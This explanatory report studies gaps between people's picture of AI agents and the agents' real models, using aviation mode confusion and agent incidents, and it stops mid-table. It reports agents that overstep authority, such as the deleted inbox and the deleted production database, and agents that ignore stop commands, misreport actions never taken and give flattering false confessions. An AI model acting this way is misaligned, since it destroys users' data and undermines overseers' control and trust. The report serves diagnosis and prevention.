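# When people's picture of an AI agent is wrong: surprising and unsafe behaviour, and how to find and reduce the gap

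## The agent's model and the person's model of it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a robot that delivers parcels or a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. People who instruct or supervise an agent rarely follow every step it takes. They rely on a picture of what it can do, what information it has, what it is trying to achieve and what it is not allowed to touch. When that picture is wrong, the agent can surprise or harm people even if it works as its makers built it to.

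Psychologists call a picture of this kind a mental model. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a person's internal representation of a system, formed from using the system and from what the person already knew and expected. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, borrowed the idea from cognitive psychology and applied it to cases such as airline pilots who were surprised by their cockpit automation. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets a user interpret and predict what a system does, mentally simulate it, and recognise its limits.

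AI research took up the subject later. In early systems with a human in the loop, the human mostly made up for what the program could not do, so people had to be what Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call "AI-aware" in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. In 2016 the International Joint Conference on AI made human-aware AI its special theme. Around the same time, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began to develop human-aware planning, in which an agent plans with both its own model and a person's model of it.

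### Markov decision processes

Comparing the two models requires a common form, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes an MDP as a repeated exchange between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, called the reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, which may mean giving up some now to get more later.

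The dynamics are the rules that determine what each action leads to, and with what probability. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state.

In symbols, an MDP is a tuple

M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ, s₀⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) the reward for taking a in s, and s₀ the starting state. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return from time t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards,

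G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Outcomes are often uncertain, so the agent compares policies by their expected return: the average return if it starts in state s and follows policy π,

V^π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s].

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher on this measure. For a task with a definite end, such as a single delivery, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

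Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every minute until it arrives, much as researchers give −1 per time step to make a robot leave a maze quickly. A route that always takes 8 minutes has a return of −8. If an obstruction added 10 minutes to one trip in ten, the expected return would be 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−18) = −9.

The MDP is an idealisation for language-model agents, because nobody writes out their full list of states and rewards. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023) use a looser definition, in which a model is any description from which one can derive the decisions the agent makes or the decisions a person expects.

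### One delivery, two models

The agent's model, M_A, consists of the states, actions, effects of actions, goals and limits that the agent uses to decide what to do. The person's model, M_H, consists of what the person believes about those same things. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents each model as a Markov decision process (MDP). The person's model may be coarser than the agent's, as when someone thinks of "the lobby" while the robot tracks its position to the centimetre.

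For example, a robot has to bring a parcel from a storeroom to an office. It can go by a corridor in 8 minutes, by a lift in 10, or across a courtyard in 12. The person who sends the robot believes all three routes are open. The robot has information the person lacks: the corridor is blocked, the lift is out of service, and its battery is at 60%, enough for any route. With a reward of −1 per minute, the returns are as follows.

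| Route | Return in M_H | Return in M_A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | −8 | never arrives |
| Lift | −10 | never arrives |
| Courtyard | −12 | −12 |

The outdoor route is the best plan in M_A but the worst in M_H, so when the person sees the robot head outdoors, they conclude that it is wasting four minutes. Both have ranked the routes correctly given the facts each had.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, treat this as the general situation in which a person cannot make sense of an agent's best behaviour, because the agent's model and the person's have diverged so far that they no longer share a best plan. Their example is a robot searching a building after a disaster, under a commander whose map predates the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths and opened others. The robot may not report every change, because the commander is running the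 whole operation and could not absorb them all.

A difference between the two models counts as a model mismatch only if correcting it would change what the person expects the agent to do. If the person wrongly assumes that the battery is full, but it has enough charge for every route, the difference is harmless because learning the true charge would not change which route they expect. If the charge were too low for the courtyard route, the same wrong assumption would be a mismatch.

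Work on human-aware planning mostly uses a second notation, which makes such differences easy to count. Sreedharan and colleagues define a planning model as a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Taking the corridor requires "robot in storeroom" and "corridor clear". It makes "robot in office" true and "robot in storeroom" false, and costs 8. In this notation, M_H and M_A have the same actions, costs and goal. Leaving the battery aside, they differ in two facts about the initial state, "corridor clear" and "lift working". Listing the differences this way lets a program search for the smallest explanation that would correct the person.

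### Where the models can differ

The delivery turns on a false belief about the current state. Variations on it show the other things a person can get wrong.

| Subject of the false belief | The person believes | What is true of the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities | It cannot open the courtyard door | It can |
| Effects of actions | Setting the parcel down alerts the recipient | It alerts nobody |
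| Current state | The corridor is clear | Its map has the corridor as blocked |
| Goal | It is to arrive as early as possible | It is to save as much battery as possible |
| Authority | It may not leave the building | It may use the courtyard |
| Quality of planning | It compares every route | It repeats whichever route worked last |

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of public problem reports about coding agents, gives real cases of several of these. One user had a false belief about the agent's abilities. They did not know it had access to the email address they used to sign in, and the address appeared in the records of ten saved changes. Authority is harder to judge, because people infer it from signals of very unequal strength: a rule that code enforces, a written instruction that the language model may or may not follow, and a habit the agent has shown so far. Yan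 found that people treat all of these as one boundary. People can also believe an agent has either more or less authority than it does. Some users of the agent Codex had switched on full access and turned approvals off, but the software still refused deletions they had explicitly authorised, because a hidden policy overrode the visible setting.

False beliefs about the effects of actions can be very simple. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a supervisor who confuses two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A person can also be too optimistic and too pessimistic about the current state at the same time. In the example map of *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), the person thinks a path is clear when it isn't, and also believes there is a fire when there is none.

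The divisions in the table depend partly on how the model is written. For example, a blocked corridor can be represented as a fact about the state or as a change in the dynamics. Chakraborti and colleagues put all map differences into the initial state and note that their algorithms treat every kind of difference the same way.

How well an agent plans is separate from what its model contains. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the person's view of the agent's planning with a separate planning function, which takes a model and returns the set of policies the person thinks the agent might choose. Someone could therefore have every fact right and still be surprised, because they think the agent plans worse or better than it does. Behaviour can also be surprising without being a mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an optimal chess move by a toddler would astonish most onlookers.

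### The agent's estimate of M_H

An agent that is supposed to allow for people's expectations has no direct access to M_H, so it needs an estimate, which is a third model alongside M_A and M_H. *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration* (Kambhampati, 2019) distinguishes the person's model from the agent's approximation of it. Chakraborti and colleagues use one symbol for both, reasoning that the approximation is all the robot has. This is convenient, but it hides the errors that can arise when the approximation differs from M_H.

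The agent's estimate of the person's beliefs can be wrong because it rests on a wrong assumption. In search and rescue, Kambhampati suggests, the agent can assume that the person still has the map they once shared. This fails if the person has received new information from another source. An agent can also infer people's beliefs about it from their actions, by working out which beliefs would make those actions sensible. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) takes this approach and assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed during the interaction, so the estimate will be wrong if the person learns something partway through.

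In the delivery case, suppose the building manager has sent all staff a notice that the lift is out, so the robot's estimate of M_H includes that fact. The person has not read the notice. The robot reports only that the corridor is blocked, and the person, who still thinks the 10-minute route by lift is available, is as puzzled as before.

The agent has no easy way to detect such a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the agent is wrong about the person's own abilities and goals. The only cue in that case is that the agent's explanation doesn't satisfy the person, and the agent should then ask for more information. The same cue seems the natural one here.

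The modelling could continue to the person's beliefs about the agent's estimate, and then to further levels. Zahedi and colleagues stop before that point because people seldom reason through many such levels and most existing work doesn't use them.

### Mismatch, malfunction and a different goal

M_A can itself be wrong about the world, so Zahedi and colleagues add a further model, the true task, which neither the person nor the agent fully knows. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally defines this problem for a learning agent, whose model is misspecified when the agent can neither represent the real process that generates its data nor approximate it arbitrarily closely. Such an agent may make bad choices even when they are rational given its model.

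Whether M_A is accurate is a separate question from whether M_H matches it. Suppose the robot's sensor mistakes a parked trolley for a wall, so the robot goes through the courtyard instead of the open corridor. A person who knows the corridor is open will expect the robot to use it, so there is a mismatch. A colleague who knows that the sensor misreads trolleys will expect the courtyard route, so there is no mismatch, even though the robot is making a poor choice. Explanations based on M_A can also repeat its errors. If the robot reported that the corridor was blocked, it would persuade the first person to give up a true belief.

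An agent malfunctions when it fails to work as built. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from reports about three coding agents and sorted them by the type of mismatch between what the user expected and what the software did. In 3 of them, the user had understood a control correctly, but the control failed. One of these users had written rules forbidding the agent to delete branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch on two occasions.

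In 17 episodes the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. One user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, so they never applied to edits it made by other means, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. In 5 more episodes users relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it, and in the last 5 they did not know that the agent or tool had the relevant capability. One person selected and coded these cases, favouring well-documented ones, so the counts don't measure how common each kind is. The distinction still matters for choosing a fix, because better code would have saved the deleted branch, while the user with the subfolder needed to know where the rules applied.

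An agent whose goal differs from the person's is a separate problem. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. An owner who knows how that program works will no longer be surprised when it does this, but it will still lose games. A useful test for telling the two problems apart is whether the person would still object if they knew everything in M_A. They wouldn't object to the courtyard route, because anyone who knew about the corridor and the lift would have chosen it too. A hidden goal can also be a mismatch, but telling the person about it removes the surprise without changing the goal.

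### Too much reliance and too little

The harm from a mismatch depends on its direction. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose terms for automation use became standard in human factors research, call overreliance *misuse* and link it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They call it *disuse* when people leave useful automation idle. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Malfunction and mismatch can therefore combine. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

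Underestimating an agent can also be unsafe, and the risk grows with what the agent can access. A person who thinks the delivery robot cannot cross the courtyard loses a few minutes carrying the parcel by hand, but a person who thinks a coding agent cannot open certain files will not protect them. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that an agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for the version-control program Git to ignore. The agent can read them. Because the programmer underestimates the agent and overestimates the protection .gitignore gives, they have no reason to check either, and may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

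## Tracing a surprise to the belief that was wrong

People who report an incident with an agent usually describe what the agent did. To prevent another, someone has to work out which belief about the agent made that action unexpected, and whether the fault lay with the belief or the agent. Aviation researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when autopilots kept doing things that airline crews had not foreseen.

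### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Human factors researchers call it an automation surprise when an automatic flight system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) trace these surprises to a gap between what the crew thinks the system will do and what it is set up to do. Pilots in their studies asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

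A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds, so turning the same dial can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the system is in one mode and its operator thinks it is in another. The operator may have selected the wrong mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself, because of a sensor reading or an earlier input, without the operator noticing.

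According to Woods and Sarter, flight crews mostly discover the gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given a command, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions can easily hold when a coding agent works unattended.

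Woods and Sarter also found that the crew and the automation had failed to coordinate in the incidents they studied. They therefore reject both the explanation designers gave them, that the system had "performed as designed" and the humans had been erratic, and the view of others that automation as such was to blame. They warn about hindsight too, because a reviewer who knows the true state of the system finds it hard to understand how the crew could have missed it.

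### An altitude capture that switched itself off

One of these surprises, small enough to work through in full, occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the "altitude capture", a function that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level it off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 only after the captain intervened.

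Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, explains the surprise by writing down two models and comparing them. In the model a pilot might plausibly hold (M_H), one control sets how the aircraft climbs and another sets whether the climb has a limit. Once set, the limit stays until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The machine (M_A) instead disarms the limit when it starts to level off, because the levelling-off mode now stops the climb. If the pilot then selects a new rate of climb, the autopilot leaves that mode and nothing remains to stop the climb at the limit.

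| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climbing | No | No | Yes |

The two models agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot expects a limit = (capture is armed) or (mode is levelling off)

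Rushby gave both models to Murφ, a program that tries every possible sequence of events and stops when it reaches a state that violates the condition. It found the sequence in the table in a quarter of a second. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same problem by inspecting a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is level. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture in the machine but not in the pilot's model. Undoing part of the repair exposed another mismatch. After one more change, the two models agreed in all seven states the system could reach. A repair that removes one mismatch can create others, so the comparison has to be run again after each repair.

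The captain's diagnosis was also wrong. On passing 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm", but the capture had armed and later disarmed itself. Anyone who believed that remark would have looked for a fault at the start of the climb, when both models still agreed.

Rushby does not know whether the specification matches the real autopilot, and the pilot's mental model is a plausible guess rather than a measured one. The comparison can therefore find possible surprises but cannot prove that there are none. It also works only for systems simple enough for someone to write out their states, which rules out language-model agents. After an incident, though, investigators need to check only the sequence of events that happened.

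### Five steps for diagnosing an incident

The same comparison can be carried out by hand on an incident with an AI agent.

1. Write down what the person expected the agent to do, using messages and settings from before the incident where possible, since memories formed afterwards include the outcome.
2. Reconstruct what the agent had at each point: its information about the current state, the instructions in the text it was working from, and the permissions and credentials it could use.
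3. Find the first point at which the two part. This is often well before the moment of surprise.
4. Name the kind of difference: abilities, effects of actions, current state, goal, authority or quality of planning.
5. Ask whether a person who knew everything found in step 2 would still have been surprised. If so, the fault lies at least partly in the agent.

In the last step, the "true model" means the state, instructions and permissions the agent had, and how its controls are supposed to work. It can't include any tendency to disregard them, because someone who knew of every such tendency would never be surprised, and the test would never reveal a fault.

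For the altitude capture, the answer to the fifth question is no. A captain who knew that a new climb rate cancels the limit at that stage would have expected the aircraft to keep climbing. The design could still be at fault, because the only sign that the autopilot had entered this vulnerable state was that one window on a display went blank a tenth of a second before the captain touched the wheel. Anyone who answers "no" should therefore also ask whether the person could have learned the true model from what the system showed them.

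In some systems, the user cannot predict the behaviour from what the display shows. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, examines another widely used autopilot, based on descriptions by Degani, Heymann and colleagues. This autopilot stores the altitude at which it begins to level off but does not display it to the pilot. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and starts to level off at 25,000. If the pilot selects a new altitude of 25,500 feet while passing 26,000, the aircraft descends to it. If the pilot selects 24,500 instead, the aircraft climbs without limit.

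In 1989, a crew climbing towards 27,000 feet met this behaviour when controllers cleared them to descend to 24,000. They entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly, and they noticed only when a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. Rushby also tested the model taught in the training manual, which led to the opposite surprise: the aircraft levelled off when the pilot expected it to keep going. The behaviour depends on a number that pilots do not see, so no model built from the information available to them could predict it. Rushby concluded that the design was flawed. More training would not have helped these pilots unless it had them note the altimeter reading at every change of mode.

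### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the exchange on his blog.

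Yue's expectation is easy to establish because she had written it in the instruction. The same arrangement had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox", so she trusted it with her real one.

It is less certain which instructions the agent was working from. A language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session approaches that limit, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, in a step called compaction. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the instruction to wait was lost. If so, her understanding of the task and the agent's diverged at the compaction, before the first deletion. From then on, she was relying on an instruction that was no longer in the agent's context.

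She was wrong about the agent's authority, thinking it still had to wait for approval. That belief rested on a more general assumption about how the agent worked, that an instruction given once would stay in force for the whole task. This resembles the five cases in Yan's study of coding agents in which users relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it. Her account of the toy inbox implies that it was too small to trigger compaction. If so, testing the agent on it could not have corrected the assumption, however long the trial lasted.

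Someone who knew about the lost instruction would probably not have been surprised by the first deletions, if the compaction had also blurred the difference between suggesting deletions and making them. But the screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it went on issuing commands. These messages came after the compaction, so the loss of the original instruction does not explain why they had no effect. Yue had to run to the computer to end the process. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, put the number of deleted emails at more than 200.

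At least part of the fault therefore lies with the agent, counting the software around the language model as part of it. The screenshot does not show whether the software held her messages until the current run finished or the model received them and carried on. These two faults need different repairs, and only a log of what reached the model, and when, could show which one happened.

### The deleted database

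In the second incident, the company PocketOS lost its production database, the one its live service depended on, in about nine seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent deleted the database and every backup stored at the same level using an API token, a credential that lets a program give commands to an online service, in this case the hosting provider Railway. PocketOS had the token for managing internet domains, and nothing made it apparent that the token could also delete production data.

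The people involved could reasonably expect that work on staging would not affect production and that a token for domains would work only for domains. But the agent's credential had much wider powers. Their picture of what the agent could do was wrong from the time the token was created, long before anyone gave the agent its task. Nobody could have noticed this by watching the agent, because nothing it had done up to then depended on those wider powers.

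This was first of all a false belief about what the agent could do. Anyone who counted on the backups was also wrong about the effects of an action, since deleting the database deleted its backups too. The agent was able to delete the database but had not been given the authority to do so. A service may accept a token for a purpose that the token's owner never agreed to.

Someone who knew exactly what the token could do would have known such a deletion was possible, but would hardly have expected one during a routine staging task. According to the fifth step, the agent is therefore partly at fault. The token's design is also at fault, because it hid a power its user needed to know about. It is unclear whether the agent also misunderstood the situation, for example by mistaking production data for staging data. A record of the commands it ran and the output it had read beforehand could show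 whether it did.

### What an agent's later explanation proves

Both agents produced apparent confessions. The PocketOS agent afterwards stated, "I violated every principle I was given." SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post and secondary source, reports that Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction and it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That answer seems inconsistent with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction.

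The agent's answer is very poor evidence, so the conflict is weaker than it looks. A language model generates a reply from the text in its context. Yue's question restated the rule, so the rule was in the context when the agent replied, even if it had been missing during the deletions. The agent could have given the same reply whether it had lost the instruction or had kept and disregarded it. The PocketOS statement is similarly weak evidence, because it repeats the accusation and gives no information about why the agent chose that token or what it thought the data was.

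Text that an agent wrote while it was acting is more useful. In Yue's screenshot, the agent had written comments next to its commands, including "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Such comments may not reveal everything that influenced the agent, but they suggest that it was working to empty the inbox, with no sign of waiting for approval. This fits Yue's explanation, but it would also fit an agent that still had the instruction and ignored it, so her explanation remains a well-informed inference. The compacted text would show whether the instruction was still there.

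### What people report, and what the counts leave out

Two studies from late 2026 collected reports on a much larger scale. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations. They excluded general complaints and cases where the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model sorted the posts, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 separate failures in total. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

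| Group of failures | Share of instances | Most reported category in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor use of time and resources, or stopping too early | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
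| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Unwarranted certainty (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Meeting a target without doing the job | 1.9% | (single category) |

The 10.3% figure for false reports of completed actions is another reason to distrust an agent's account of itself. Some failures also directly give people a wrong picture of the agent. For example, one user complained that an agent had claimed it could not send email when it had a working Gmail connection. Anyone who believed that claim would have underestimated the agent's abilities.

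These categories describe behaviour, which is not enough to identify the false belief. When a user reports that "it ignored my instruction", compaction may have removed the instruction, the file containing it may never have loaded, or the model may have read it and done something else. A forum post seldom contains enough detail for the second step of the diagnosis.

The counts also don't give a failure rate. Failure reports make up 2.7% of the posts, but nobody knows how many tasks the same people delegated without incident. The sorting program was set to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures. The results also depend heavily on the choice of community. The forum for users of Anthropic's Claude supplied 28% of all posts but 46% of those reporting failures, while a forum for people who run models on their own machines supplied 30% of all posts but only 13% of the failure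 reports. That difference may reflect what people discuss in each forum more than how well the agents work.

Mittal and colleagues tested whether the failures reported most often on Reddit are also the ones users experience most often. They showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of the failures and asked which they had experienced. The two rankings of failure categories had almost no correlation (a coefficient of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the ranking by experience is rough, but a strong relationship would probably still have been visible. Excessive flattery or apology shows the mismatch most clearly. Of the 16 people asked about it, 13 had experienced it, yet it accounts for 1.3% of the Reddit instances, and none of the 73 participants mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

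The participants also rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. If they are right, posts will under-represent severe failures, because people cannot write about failures they have not noticed.

Wang and colleagues started from two public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news coverage. They kept 695 incidents in which the failure arose between a system and the people using or encountering it, and sorted them into 12 types. An incident could belong to more than one type.

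In the most common type, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. This type is the closest to this report's subject. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. The next most common types are incidents in which people could not tell where information came from (224) and incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it had further effects (152). The other types range from 38 to 88 incidents. The collection covers far more than autonomous agents. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the person was involved at each step, and many of these concern ordinary chatbots.

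The types mostly describe what the person could not see, stop or undo. Wang and colleagues use the OpenClaw incident as an example of a failed attempt to stop an agent, and PocketOS as an example of having no time to try. This is useful for designing controls, but it describes a later stage of each failure than the diagnosis above, which traces the OpenClaw incident to a compaction and PocketOS to a token.

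Wang and colleagues say their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is. News coverage favours severe and unusual events, and an organisation that catches a failure internally has little reason to publicise it. The databases also miss known events. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The researchers also checked 280 entries that their search had missed and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that share holds for the rest, they missed around 230 incidents.

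### A test with a known number of runs

To calculate how often something goes wrong, we also need to count the runs in which nothing did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* by running agents on a fixed set of tasks. They measured overreach, which they defined as an action beyond what the user's task called for or the user had authorised.

The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, began with 44 real cases of overreach from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but it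 overreaches by also using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. The agent could finish every task without overreaching, but no access control prevented it from overreaching. They ran each task with four language models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the results, and a person who labelled 100 of the runs agreed with its verdict on overreach in 97.

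Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Runs that completed the task included overreach about as often as runs in general, at 19.1%.

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions in the material. Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm made no statistically clear difference to how often they overreached. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached less often (14.0% compared with 21.6%), but consulting may not have been the cause.

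The 19.2% overreach rate that Zhang and colleagues report is good evidence that current agents go beyond what users authorised even without an attacker involved, and it allows comparisons between agents on the same tasks. It doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them, because the test didn't measure normal use. The rate may be too high for everyday tasks, which presumably contain fewer pressures to overreach. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overreached, then added pressures that make it more likely. The rate may also be too low, because the judge looked only for actions listed in advance, and so missed any other overreach, and because each task was limited to five minutes.

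The test also doesn't measure surprise. Its user was simulated and answered only when the agent asked, so the test didn't record any real person's expectations. Real users might have welcomed an action that the test counts as overreach, or objected to one it didn't list.

Small changes in wording can also change such rates a lot. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was left out. For every model tested on both versions, the rate was 12 to 17 percentage points higher without the statement. A person may have such a limit in mind but not think to write it down, in which case the person and the agent start with different pictures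 of what the agent is allowed to do.

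## How people form expectations of an agent, and how to measure them

Investigating an incident reveals what one person expected of the agent, but only after the harm has happened. Finding wrong expectations earlier requires measuring them in the people who will use the agent. They already have expectations before they give it a first task, and some of these are wrong.

### Where the first picture comes from

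People tend to treat a system as a person when it resembles one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists fluent language, an emotional tone and even a pair of eyes as triggers, along with the words people use to describe AI and decades of science fiction. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, cite earlier findings that people also expect human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

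People also form expectations from marketing. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 products advertised as AI agents. The advertising promised three kinds of help: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides or websites, and doing research or giving advice. Some of these products could not act on their own at all, so a buyer can learn little from the word "agent" about what a product can do. Test scores can also mislead. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect the same gains on tasks nobody has tested.

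People who run into a system's weaknesses early tend to underestimate it later, according to research that Seymour and colleagues review. The 20 students in their own study had learned how to word requests mostly by trial and error, and otherwise from friends and social media. None mentioned guidance from the company that made the tool.

### Generalising from one answer to another question

Nobody can try a system on everything, so people watch it do a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. They write it as

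b(x | x′, f)

which stands for a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to a different question x′.

The researchers measured this with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

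In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most estimates did not change, which is reasonable because a right answer about a television sitcom is no reason to revise a forecast about arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and in the next stage they mostly used pairs it predicted would do so. This produced 18,972 examples. Because of this selection, the examples help show how people generalise but not how often an ordinary observation changes someone's mind.

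People's generalisations were fairly predictable. For the final test, Vafa and colleagues collected at least eight responses to each of 492 question pairs. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on the earlier answers. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that used only whether the model being judged had answered x′ correctly scored 60%, so the content of the questions mattered. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

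### Why a more capable model could do worse

An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. When people choose what to hand over, the result also depends on their choices:

performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of the work that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model raises t, but it can also change h.

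Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as A on every question. Suppose a user works out that A can only do arithmetic, gives it only arithmetic questions, and gets 100% right answers. The same user sees B succeed at multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, so a third of its answers are wrong.

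To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For a single question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that it will be right. Confidence earns points on questions the model gets right, and doubt earns points on those it gets wrong. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

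| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
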